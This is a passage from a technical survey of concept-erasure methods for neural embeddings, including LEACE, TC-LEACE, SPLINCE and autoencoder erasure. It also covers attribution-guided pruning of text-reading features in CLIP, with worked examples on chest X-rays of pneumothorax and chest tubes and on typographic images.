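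#### Obliviator and the cost of erasure

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, aim at independence directly. Their method, Obliviator, minimizes a measure of dependence called HSIC, which one can estimate from $n$ examples as

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{trace}(K H L H).$$

Entry $(i, j)$ of $K$ is the similarity of embeddings $i$ and $j$, and entry $(i, j)$ of $L$ is the similarity of their concept labels. Multiplying by $H$ subtracts averages. The value is high if examples with the same label tend to have similar embeddings. For suitable similarity functions, such as one that decays with squared distance, the true value is zero only if the embedding and the concept are independent.

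Each round of Obliviator has two steps. The first trains a small network to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept while keeping the output dependent on the original embedding and, if available, on task labels. The second selects nonlinear features of the output that retain useful information but have no covariance with the concept, and these become the input to the next round. Because the erasure is gradual, Akbari and colleagues can measure how much task accuracy is lost with each further reduction in leakage.

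They tested Obliviator on biographies and on two sets of tweets, where the concept was race as inferred from dialect. The best earlier methods stopped 8 to 14 percentage points short of full erasure, while Obliviator reduced nonlinear classifiers' accuracy in predicting the concept to nearly that of always guessing the majority class. Task accuracy fell less when task labels were available during erasure, and generally less for embeddings from newer language models. It fell more when the sample was skewed, for example when 80% of the happy tweets but only 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English.

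#### Erasure with an autoencoder

Much of that cost appears to come from Obliviator rather than from the embeddings. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. The first network turns an embedding $x$ into an edited vector $e(x)$. The second reconstructs $x$ from $e(x)$ and the concept label $c$. Training minimizes

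$$\lVert x - d(e(x), c) \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(e(x), c),$$

averaged over the data in the first term. Since the second network gets the label separately, $e(x)$ doesn't need to contain the concept, but it does need everything else. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between keeping information and removing the concept.

Simai and colleagues compared the methods on the biographies at similar levels of gender leakage. The ranges for Obliviator cover versions with and without profession labels. The autoencoder never uses these labels.

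| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | about 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

When gender accuracy on BERT embeddings is 56%, which is close to chance, the autoencoder keeps 13 to 18 points more profession accuracy than Obliviator does on the same embeddings. The loss of profession accuracy measured with Obliviator was therefore not inherent in the data. All of these results are for text and may not carry over to image encoders such as CLIP.

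According to *MANCE* (2026), Obliviator's output may have a different number of dimensions from the original embedding, in which case existing probes and CLIP's text vectors would no longer work with it. Giving the autoencoder the same concept label for every embedding it reconstructs avoids this problem. The resulting vector is in the original space and depends only on $e(x)$, though it includes any reconstruction error. *MANCE* supplements other erasers by keeping their edits close to the region where natural embeddings lie, which is meant to limit collateral damage.

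Simai and colleagues also prove that if reconstruction is perfect and $e(x)$ is independent of the concept, then $e(x)$ keeps as much information about the input as any independent representation can. Training doesn't guarantee either condition, so a developer still has to test the result with several kinds of nonlinear classifier. The proof also assumes that the concept varies independently of everything else in the input. In a simulation, small departures from this assumption caused only small losses, but the departure in the Waterbirds training set is large.

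## Erasure when the concept is correlated with the task

Spurious features do the most harm when they are correlated with the label, and that is also when they are hardest to erase. For example, a chest tube in an X-ray often means that the patient has a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), because doctors insert the tube to drain the air. An edit that removes everything correlated with the tube also removes some of the evidence for the pneumothorax. Some of this damage comes from estimating the concept with a classifier, but some remains even when the estimate is exact.

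### Probes that pick up task features

INLP trains a probe to predict the concept and projects out the probe's weights. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that such a probe can use task features even when it could predict the concept perfectly from the concept's own coordinates. Training favours the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest example. If the task features also predict the concept in the examples nearest the boundary, giving them some weight widens the margin.

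Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding is positive for waterbirds and negative for landbirds, and the second is positive for water and negative for land. The probe has to identify the background in four photos:

| Photo | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Waterbird, faint water | (1, 1) |
| Landbird, faint land | (−1, −1) |
| Landbird, vivid water | (−1, 3) |
| Waterbird, vivid land | (1, −3) |

The second coordinate alone identifies every background, with a margin of 1. But weighting both coordinates equally gives a margin of about 1.41, so the widest-margin probe has weights proportional to $(1, 1)$. Projecting out this direction changes the first coordinate from $x_1$ to $(x_1 - x_2)/2$. Before the edit, a bird classifier that uses only the first coordinate ignores the background. The edit makes it depend on the background, so it gives a waterbird over vivid water, at $(1, 3)$, a score of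 −1 and calls it a landbird. A second round of INLP would remove the only direction left, along with all information about the bird.

Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on text classifiers they had trained to ignore the concept by using only examples with the same concept value. A good removal method should not change such a classifier. In one dataset, the task was to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing unless the concept and the label were uncorrelated. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

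Stopping early didn't solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues tested this on a synthetic dataset where the concept and the label agreed 80% of the time. At the round where task accuracy began to drop, a common place to stop, changing the concept in the text changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal began. They recommend testing any removal method on a classifier that ignores the concept, to check that the method doesn't make the classifier depend on it.

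One response, used in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023), is to estimate the concept and task directions together and keep them perpendicular, so that the concept direction can't include part of the task direction. But Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, point out that such methods keep more task information by giving up linear guardedness.

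LEACE doesn't use a probe, so it avoids probe errors. But when the tube and the pneumothorax usually appear together, the difference in averages that LEACE relies on includes part of the difference between the diagnoses, as it did for birds and backgrounds. He et al. prove that a better estimate can't fix this, because the conflict comes from the goal of erasing the concept from the data as a whole.

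### Guardedness overall and within each class

Let $\pi_1$ be the share of X-rays with a tube that show a pneumothorax, and let $\pi_0$ be the same share for X-rays without a tube. The difference $\beta = \pi_1 - \pi_0$ measures the association between the concept and the task.

An embedding is guarded within each class if X-rays with the same diagnosis have the same average embedding with and without a tube. Any linear score then averages $a$ for X-rays without a pneumothorax and $a + d$ for those with one, whether or not there is a tube. The average score is therefore $a + \pi_1 d$ for X-rays with a tube and $a + \pi_0 d$ for those without, so the two averages differ by $\beta d$.

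Guardedness overall requires this difference to be zero. If $\beta$ isn't zero, $d$ must be zero, so every linear score has the same average for both diagnoses. An embedding that keeps a linear signal for the task therefore can't be guarded both overall and within each class.

To be useful, a linear score from an embedding that is guarded overall has to treat the two groups differently. Suppose the diagnoses are $d$ apart in both groups, and let $a_1$ and $a_0$ be the average scores for X-rays without a pneumothorax, with and without a tube. Equal group averages require $a_1 + \pi_1 d = a_0 + \pi_0 d$, so

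$$a_1 - a_0 = -\beta d.$$

With a positive association, a tube has to lower the score for patients with the same diagnosis.

For example, suppose that half of the X-rays show a tube, and that 80% of those with a tube and 20% of those without show a pneumothorax, so $\beta = 0.6$. The embedding's first coordinate is 1 for a pneumothorax and 0 otherwise, and its second is 1 for a tube and 0 otherwise. LEACE then gives these results:

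| X-ray | Share of data | Original | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.5) |
| Pneumothorax only | 10% | (1, 0) | (1.3, 0.5) |
| Tube only | 10% | (0, 1) | (−0.3, 0.5) |
| Both | 40% | (1, 1) | (0.7, 0.5) |

The second coordinate no longer contains any information about the tube, but a tube now lowers the first coordinate by 0.6. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can use the first coordinate to tell whether a patient has a tube. The two most common kinds of X-ray, those with both the disease and a tube and those with neither, used to be 1 apart on the first coordinate and are now 0.4 apart. A threshold at 0.5 still separates the diagnoses here, but real embeddings vary around these points, so the smaller gap would cause more errors.

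Nonlinear erasure has the same problem. If an embedding is completely independent of the tube, any score computed from it that is also independent of the tube within each diagnosis must be independent of the diagnosis. The proof is the same, with averages of the score replaced by averages of any function of it. Even a perfect nonlinear eraser would therefore leave information about the tube within diagnoses, unless it also removed everything about the diagnosis.

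When $\beta = 0$ the conflict disappears, but erasing the concept overall doesn't guarantee that it is erased within each class. He and colleagues give the example of an embedding that records only whether two independent coin flips differ. The embedding alone reveals nothing about either coin, but anyone who also knows one result can work out the other.

### Task-conditional LEACE

He and colleagues propose erasing the concept within each class instead. Let $q$ be the share of X-rays with a pneumothorax. For diagnosis $y$, let $\mu_y$ be the average embedding, $\rho_y$ the share with a tube, and $c_y$ the covariance between the embedding and the tube label within that diagnosis. The overall covariance that LEACE removes is

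$$s = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

The last term points along the difference between the diagnoses. It is present only because tubes are more common in one diagnosis than in the other, and removing it causes the loss in task performance. Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) removes $c_0$ and $c_1$ but keeps this term.

The edit applies the ordinary LEACE formula to two artificial concepts, one for each diagnosis. The concept for diagnosis $y$ equals $z - \rho_y$ for X-rays with that diagnosis and 0 for all others, where $z$ is 1 for X-rays with a tube and 0 for those without. The edit therefore removes at most two directions, while LEACE removes one.

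In the example above, TC-LEACE maps every X-ray without a pneumothorax to $(0, 0.2)$ and every X-ray with one to $(1, 0.8)$. The diagnosis coordinate hasn't changed, and the tube coordinate is now the probability of a tube given the diagnosis. For patients with the same diagnosis, the embedding no longer depends on the tube. Someone who sees only the embedding can still guess that a patient with a pneumothorax probably has a tube, which TC-LEACE allows by design.

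Fitting TC-LEACE requires labels for both the task and the concept, but applying it requires neither, since the same map is used for every X-ray. An earlier paper, *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026), fits a separate LEACE projection for each class and refits them every five epochs while the encoder trains. Choosing among those projections requires the class label or a prediction of it. TC-LEACE avoids that step, but unlike ordinary LEACE, it requires the publisher of a shared encoder to know the task before computing the edit.

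### The test on chest X-rays

He and colleagues tested both methods on CANDID-PTX, a set of 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand in which experts had outlined each pneumothorax and chest tube. A pneumothorax appears in 3,196 images, a tube in 1,423, and both in 1,253. Thus 88% of X-rays with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without, so $\beta$ is about 0.77.

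The main encoder was RAD-DINO, which was trained on chest X-rays without diagnostic labels. They split the data by patient and trained attackers to predict the tube from embeddings that the eraser had not been fitted on. For the tests within each diagnosis, the attacker's input also included the true diagnosis. In each split, they used logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data. All results are AUROCs, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

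| Prediction | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube within diagnosis, selected attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube within diagnosis, logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE lowered the linear probe's AUROC by 0.176 and the neural network's by only 0.021. The evidence for a pneumothorax was mostly still in the embedding, but a linear probe couldn't use it. As the theory predicts, 73% of the linear probe's drop came from comparisons between X-rays with a tube and X-rays without one. The AUROC for telling a pneumothorax with a tube from an X-ray with neither fell from about 0.95 to 0.61. For a pneumothorax without a tube, it fell from 0.886 to 0.808. Treated cases, which have a tube,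 went from being easier to detect than untreated ones to being harder.

Despite this loss, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. The usual checks would have missed this. A linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, as LEACE guarantees. Predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone gives an AUROC of $0.5 + \beta/2$, or 0.886. The attacker that saw only the embedding scored lower, at 0.804, which could wrongly suggest that the embedding reveals nothing beyond the diagnosis.

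TC-LEACE reduced the linear probe's loss from 0.176 to 0.042, with nearly the same leakage within diagnoses as LEACE. Preserving the tube as a shortcut could explain part of the improvement, but not all of it, because on X-rays without a tube the linear probe's AUROC was 0.854 after TC-LEACE and 0.808 after LEACE.

TC-LEACE's guarantee was weaker on new patients because only 170 X-rays in the whole dataset show a tube without a pneumothorax. Each fit had about 100 of them for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions. This is probably why the logistic-regression attacker did slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE. Some of LEACE's leakage is not due to estimation error, because some remained when He and colleagues included the released embeddings in the fitting data. That attacker's AUROCs within the two diagnoses were then 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, compared with 0.502 and 0.483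 after TC-LEACE.

Results were similar with two other encoders, the general-purpose DINOv2 and the medical BiomedCLIP. TC-LEACE removed about three quarters of the linear loss with each, but leakage within diagnoses was 0.025 higher than with LEACE for DINOv2 and 0.023 higher for BiomedCLIP. All this evidence comes from one hospital and one pair of labels, and He and colleagues had explored the data before fixing their hypotheses.

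### Preserving the task signal with SPLINCE

SPLINCE, which Holstege and colleagues called SPLICE in an early version of their paper, is meant to protect the task while keeping guardedness overall. Like LEACE, it makes the covariance between the embedding and the concept zero. It also leaves the embedding's covariance with the task label unchanged. Among the projections that meet both conditions, it uses the one that changes the embeddings least.

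This doesn't avoid the conflict. After any edit that guards the concept overall, the left side of the covariance formula is zero, so

$$(1-q)\,c_0' + q\,c_1' = -q(1-q)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(\mu_1' - \mu_0'),$$

where the primes mark quantities after the edit. SPLINCE keeps the difference between the class averages, $\mu_1' - \mu_0'$. If the concept and the task are associated, the right side can't be zero, so at least one class still contains a linear signal for the concept.

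In the example with four kinds of X-ray, LEACE shrinks the average difference between diagnoses on the first coordinate from 1 to 0.64. SPLINCE restores the difference to 1 by stretching that coordinate by a factor of 1.56. The shift caused by the tube grows by the same factor, from 0.6 to 0.94, so the stretching does not reduce the overlap between the four kinds of X-ray.

A linear classifier trained from scratch can achieve the same stretching with larger weights. Holstege and colleagues prove that projections that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions if the user refits a linear classifier without regularization. On CANDID-PTX, He and colleagues found that the AUROC of refitted linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009 between SPLINCE and LEACE.

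SPLINCE can still help when the user keeps an existing classifier or penalizes large weights. Holstege and colleagues trained regularized classifiers on biographies and toxic comments in which the concept and the label were correlated, then tested them on data without the correlation. As the training correlation grew stronger, SPLINCE beat LEACE on average and worst-group accuracy.

They also edited the last layer of language models to remove gender stereotypes about professions while preserving factual gender, as in "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit increase in a profession's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59 before editing, 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLINCE. For factual gender, the factor was 15.71 before editing, 12.14 after LEACE and 24.27 after SPLINCE, so preserving the covariance strengthened the model's use of factual gender.

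### Subtracting the concept by regression

*Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues, 2023) fits a linear regression that predicts each coordinate of the embedding from protected features such as age, sex and race, then keeps only what the regression doesn't explain. This requires labels for those features on every new image. For a single binary concept, the method removes the difference between the two groups' average embeddings.

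Erasure works well by the usual test, which is whether a linear classifier can still predict the erased concept. On embeddings from Google's chest X-ray model, erasure lowered the classifier's AUROC for predicting a patient's sex from 0.979 to 0.507. Performance in diagnosing diseases fell by 1.39% for that model and rose slightly for some others.

He and colleagues tested the method on CANDID-PTX with the tube as the concept and found that it increased leakage within diagnoses. The table shows AUROCs for a neural network that predicts the tube given the diagnosis.

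| Encoder | Original | After regression-based orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.877 | 0.944 |
| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.880 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.803 | 0.946 |

As an extreme example, suppose an embedding has only one coordinate, which is 1 for a pneumothorax and 0 otherwise. With the same 80% and 20% as before, its average is 0.8 with a tube and 0.2 without. To make the averages equal, the method lowers the value by 0.6 for every X-ray with a tube, relative to the others. Two patients with a pneumothorax, one with a tube and one without, had the same value before the edit but now differ by 0.6, so the edit has added information about the tube to the embedding.

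The result is consistent with the test by Weber and colleagues, who measured how well a classifier could predict the protected features across all patients. But it means that the score on that test can be near 0.5 even when leakage has increased within each diagnosis. The increase should be smaller for concepts that are weakly associated with the task.

### Predicting the cost on 85 pairs of face attributes

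He and colleagues tested how the harm from erasure depends on the strength of the association, using pairs of CelebA attributes with one as the task and the other as the concept. They chose 100 pairs before the main experiment, and 85 had enough images in all four groups. The associations ranged from 0 to 0.684, the value for smiling and high cheekbones. They tested CLIP and three other general-purpose encoders.

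They also derived a formula that estimates the cost before any erasure. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the average scores of the two classes, in standard deviations, and assume that the scores have normal distributions with equal spread and that $\Delta$ is the same with and without the concept. For a positive association, the shift of $-\beta\Delta$ reduces the AUROC for telling positives with the concept from negatives without it to

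$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-\beta)\,\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Without the shift, it would be $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt{2})$. If that is 0.886 and $\beta$ is 0.77, the formula gives about 0.61. The opposite comparison, between positives without the concept and negatives with it, becomes easier, with $1 + \beta$ in place of $1 - \beta$. But the comparisons that become harder are always the more common of the two, so the average usually falls.

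On CelebA, the estimates of this part of the linear probe's loss were off by about 0.003 on average and explained 92% to 96% of the variation between pairs. On CANDID-PTX, the formula predicted a loss of 0.146, but the measured loss was 0.128, partly because LEACE's guarantee held only approximately on new patients. The formula greatly overestimates the loss for neural networks, so it is useful mainly when people will train linear probes on the embeddings.

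Most of the 85 associations were weak, and the effects were small. Averaged over all pairs, the loss from comparisons between images with and without the concept was 0.011 to 0.014, depending on the encoder. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations, the loss was 0.031 to 0.039, and TC-LEACE reduced it by about two thirds. In the middle third, TC-LEACE made almost no difference, and in the weakest third it was worse than LEACE by less than 0.001. TC-LEACE can remove two directions where LEACE removes one, and with almost no association there is little task signal to protect.

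The average gain over all pairs was about 0.007, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so one of the study's planned hypotheses failed. The benefit for strongly associated pairs fits the theory and the X-ray results, but developers have little reason to use TC-LEACE to erase a weakly associated concept.

After LEACE, attackers could recover the concepts about as well within each class as across all faces. Within-class leakage above chance was still 91.5% to 97.3% of its original level.

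### From privacy to robustness

The study by He and colleagues is about privacy. A hospital shares embeddings for detecting pneumothorax but wants to hide its patients' treatment history. The recipient is allowed to infer a chest drain from the diagnosis, because the hospital has agreed to share evidence of the diagnosis. A developer concerned with robustness instead wants the classifier to work on patients who haven't yet been treated, and pneumothorax detectors can perform worse on these patients. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), a classifier scored an AUROC of 0.85 on X-rays with drains and 0.77 on those without.

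The conflict between the two kinds of guardedness applies to both aims, since the proof doesn't depend on the reason for erasing the concept. Erasing within classes is often the better target for robustness too. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, give an argument for cases where the disease affects the image. Suppose that, among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier's predictions have the same distribution with and without the concept. Its average loss for each diagnosis then doesn't depend on the concept either. The overall loss therefore stays the same at a hospital where the concept is more or less common within either diagnosis, provided that the share of patients with the disease and the appearance of each group's images don't change.

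Under their assumptions, the best classifier with this kind of stability uses only the features that the disease causes. Its predictions differ between patients with and without the concept whenever the disease is more common in one group. Requiring predictions to be independent of the concept overall would then rule out this classifier.

The right target can differ when the input causes the label. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of predicting whether readers will vote a product review helpful. The text influences their votes, and if an outside factor such as the type of product affects both sentiment and votes, predictions should be independent of sentiment overall. In the paper's experiments, models did best on shifted data when the training penalty matched the causal direction. On one dataset, the wrong penalty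 made a model more sensitive to changes in sentiment words.

In the contradiction task with negation words, annotators had written sentences to fit a given label. Veitch and colleagues found that penalizing dependence within each class greatly improved worst-group accuracy on this task, but penalizing overall dependence didn't. These experiments changed how the model was trained, so they support targeting dependence within each class but not TC-LEACE in particular.

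The performance drops measured on CANDID-PTX don't apply directly to other settings. The test patients had the same association between tubes and pneumothorax as the training patients, so using the tube raised a classifier's score. Some of LEACE's drop from 0.907 to 0.731 may therefore come from losing a shortcut that a developer would want to remove. The drop on X-rays without tubes is clearer evidence of damage.

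The leakage figures don't carry over directly either, since a pneumothorax classifier might not use a tube signal that an attacker can find.

A developer can also reweight the training data so that the concept and the label are no longer associated, which removes the conflict. Makar and D'Amour give each example the weight $P(y)P(z)/P(y,z)$, where $y$ is the label, $z$ is the concept value, and $P$ is the share of the data with that value or combination. In CANDID-PTX, each of the 170 X-rays with a tube but no pneumothorax would get a weight of about seven. Such large weights make the results depend heavily on a few images.

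Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, tested a different approach to the same problem of drains and pneumothorax. They left the embeddings unchanged and corrected the classifier's output separately for X-rays with and without a drain, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. For example, if the disease is present in 75% of X-rays with a drain and 25% of those without, and the shared rate is set to 50%, the correction divides the predicted odds by three for X-rays with a drain and multiplies them by three for the rest.

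Unlike He and colleagues, they measured how well the classifier works when the shortcut fails. The "aligned" test compares X-rays showing both a pneumothorax and a drain with X-rays showing neither. The "misaligned" test compares X-rays showing a pneumothorax but no drain with X-rays showing a drain but no pneumothorax.

| Model | Correction | Aligned AUROC | Misaligned AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, fully trained on the task | Before | 0.995 | 0.226 |
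| DenseNet, fully trained on the task | After | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Classifier on frozen MedImageInsight embeddings | Before | 0.899 | 0.640 |
| Classifier on frozen MedImageInsight embeddings | After | 0.731 | 0.895 |

Before the correction, the DenseNet did much worse than guessing when the presence or absence of a drain suggested the wrong diagnosis, but its scores still contained enough evidence of the disease for the correction to raise the result to 0.73. With the frozen medical encoder, the corrected misaligned score was well above the aligned one, which suggests that the method overcorrected and treated a drain as evidence against a pneumothorax. LEACE caused the same kind of reversal on CANDID-PTX. The test set had only 100 X-rays. The correction also requires knowing whether each new X-ray shows a drain. A hospital with a reliable drain detector could apply it to its own classifier,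 but the publisher of a shared encoder can't correct the outputs of classifiers that other people will build.

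## Pruning features with the help of explanations

To erase a concept, a developer has to know what it is and label images for it. Attribution methods can help find the concept by estimating how much each part of an input contributed to a network's output. They can reveal, for example, that a model relies on a logo. The developer can then prune the parts of the network that respond to logos by setting their activations to zero or shrinking them. Pruning can also guard against flaws that nobody has found yet, by shrinking the activations of parts that the network doesn't use on a set of clean images.

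### Explaining why two embeddings are similar

The heatmaps that exposed the horse classifier came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP takes the network's output score and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. If neuron $j$ has received a share $R_j$ of the score, LRP divides that share among the neurons that feed into $j$, in proportion to what each one contributed. Neuron $i$ in the layer below then has

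$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j,$$

where $a_i$ is its activation and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to $j$. If two neurons contributed 4 and 2 to a neuron whose share is 3, they receive 2 and 1.

An encoder has no class score to distribute, but search tools and many classifiers depend on the dot product of two embeddings. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, extended LRP to dot products with a method called BiLRP. For images $x$ and $x'$, it computes

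$$\sum_m \mathrm{LRP}(\phi_m, x) \otimes \mathrm{LRP}(\phi_m, x'),$$

where $\phi_m$ is the $m$-th coordinate of the embedding. LRP divides each coordinate among the regions of its image. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every region's share in one image by every region's share in the other, which gives a contribution for each pair of regions.

For example, suppose that X-ray A has the embedding $(4, 1)$ and X-ray B has $(2, 1)$, so their dot product is 9. LRP attributes 3 of A's first coordinate to a printed label and 1 to the lungs, and all of B's first coordinate to a label. Both second coordinates come from the lungs. The pairs then contribute:

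| | Label in B | Lungs in B |
|---|---|---|
| Label in A | 6 | 0 |
| Lungs in A | 2 | 1 |

Two thirds of the similarity comes from the pair of labels and only a ninth from the pair of lungs.

The contributions add up exactly to the dot product in networks that have only simple rectifying units and no bias terms, but the sum can be approximate in other networks. An embedding with 1,024 coordinates needs 2,048 runs of LRP for each pair of images, although Eberle and colleagues reduced the number of runs by first projecting the embedding to fewer dimensions. To check the method, they trained a network to reproduce a hand-written similarity function whose correct explanation they knew. BiLRP recovered that explanation better than a simpler gradient-based method. According to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), researchers have since applied BiLRP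 to text encoders.

### X-rays matched by their annotations

Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to look for Clever Hans effects in foundation models. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their 2024 preprint in 2025 as *Explainable AI Reveals Clever Hans Effects in Unsupervised Learning Models*.

One of their tests in the preprint simulated the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when few X-rays of COVID patients were available. They combined 2,597 older X-rays without COVID from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 X-rays from a GitHub collection, 342 of which showed COVID. They then trained a linear classifier on embeddings from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and their captions.

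The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6% on the whole test set but only 75.2% on the GitHub images. It wrongly diagnosed COVID in 40% of the GitHub X-rays without the disease and in none of the NIH ones. The test set contained only 25 such GitHub X-rays, so the 40% is a rough estimate based on ten misdiagnosed images.

PubMedCLIP's embeddings were a poor basis for this task. BiLRP showed that pairs of COVID X-rays had similar embeddings largely because both images had text-like annotations. Heatmaps also showed that the classifier used marks in the upper right corner as evidence against COVID. The marks on the GitHub X-rays differed from those on the NIH X-rays, which made up most of the negative training examples, so the classifier often labeled healthy patients in the GitHub data as having COVID.

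Comparing accuracy by source would also have revealed a problem, but only to someone who knew where each image came from. BiLRP works without the source or a downstream task, but a person has to look at the pairs and recognize that the highlighted regions are irrelevant. Kauffmann and colleagues report no repaired version of PubMedCLIP, so this case is evidence for the diagnosis but not for pruning.

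### Pruning the feature maps that respond to text

Kauffmann and colleagues repaired the original CLIP, in a version with a ResNet-50 image encoder, for the task of sorting photos into eight kinds of truck. BiLRP traced the similarity between two photos of garbage trucks to a text logo in the lower left corner. When they added a similar logo to every test photo, the accuracy of a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. In 55.1% of its errors, the classifier then labelled another kind of truck as a garbage truck.

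Two encoders trained without captions, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, lost at most 0.3 points. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute CLIP's flaw mainly to its training objective, because text in an image helps CLIP match the image with its caption. This is plausible, but CLIP was also trained on different images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the objective's effect.

To remove the flaw, they deleted the feature maps in an early layer of CLIP that responded most strongly to text. The results depended on how many they deleted:

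| Feature maps removed | Accuracy on original photos | Accuracy with a logo in every photo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing one map recovered most of the loss, and removing five recovered all of it. The gain from 85.0% to 85.2% on the original photos is one of the 400 test images, so it is better to read it as no change. With 20 maps removed, the logo still made no difference, but accuracy fell by almost four points on both sets. A developer who looked only at the gap between the two columns would have missed this drop.

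The preprint reports the edited CLIP's accuracy only on trucks, but the same maps might matter for reading road signs or finding a product by its name. The edit also leaves other flaws in place. On photos of 16 kinds of fish, BiLRP showed that CLIP matched images by the faces of the people holding the fish, and Kauffmann and colleagues did not test a correction for this. Removing face features from a shared encoder would be hard to justify, since many other tasks need them.

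Attribution can also guide changes to the input instead of the network. In a study of factory defects, Kauffmann and colleagues found that a simple detector relied partly on high-frequency detail. They then blurred the images before passing them to PatchCore, a stronger detector that uses features from a pretrained encoder. A change in how the images were resized lowered PatchCore's F1 score from 0.92 to 0.85 without the blur, but only from 0.97 to 0.96 with it.

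### Removing attention heads that read text

Newer CLIP models are mostly transformers, so the parts to prune are attention heads rather than feature maps. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads that carry text by adding words to the bottom of 10,000 photos and measuring how much of each head's attention to the image fell on the words. In a small CLIP model, the highest-scoring head also reacted to some ordinary photos, many of which had watermarks or copyright tags.

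The Dyslexify method goes through the heads from the highest score to the lowest. It removes a head's contribution to the summary vector if this improves accuracy on photos with misleading words. It stops when accuracy on ordinary photos has fallen by one percentage point, or after skipping ten heads in a row. In tests on five CLIP models, it removed at most 10.1% of the heads.

The edit raised accuracy by up to 22 points on photos from 100 ImageNet classes with misleading words added to the images. Accuracy on the ordinary photos changed by less than one point, as the stopping rule was meant to ensure. However, the rule doesn't protect accuracy on other tasks. One model lost 1.7 points on classifying types of aircraft and 1.2 points on classifying types of food.

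In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue that attention is an incomplete guide because it shows which patches a head attends to but not what the head passes on. They trained a small network to split each head's output into patterns and then scored the heads in two ways. The attribution score measures how much a pattern would strengthen if the head attended more to patches with text, compared with attending more to other patches. The clarity score measures the similarity among the images that activate a pattern. Patterns that respond to text tend to have low clarity because the images that activate them often have only text in common.

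In the selected heads, Liu and colleagues redirected the summary vector's attention away from the image patches. The accuracies are averages over five CLIP models. RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT are datasets of photos with misleading text.

| Edit | Ordinary photos | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
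| Heads with low clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Heads with high text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |

Attribution did better than attention on all three sets of attacked photos, but only slightly on PAINT. Choosing heads by clarity needs no class labels or added text, and it lowered the score on ordinary photos by about one point.

Both edits apply to the summary vector, so they help systems that use CLIP's usual embedding. As Hufe and colleagues point out, many systems that answer questions about images also use the vectors for individual patches, and text in an image can still influence those systems. Hufe and colleagues recommend their edited models for uses where the danger of being misled by text outweighs the value of reading it.

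### Pruning for flaws that nobody has seen

All these repairs were possible because someone had noticed that CLIP relied on text. A hospital that downloads an encoder may have only a few hundred images of its own, with no logos or watermarks. Heatmaps of those images will look fine even if a watermark would distort the encoder's embeddings.

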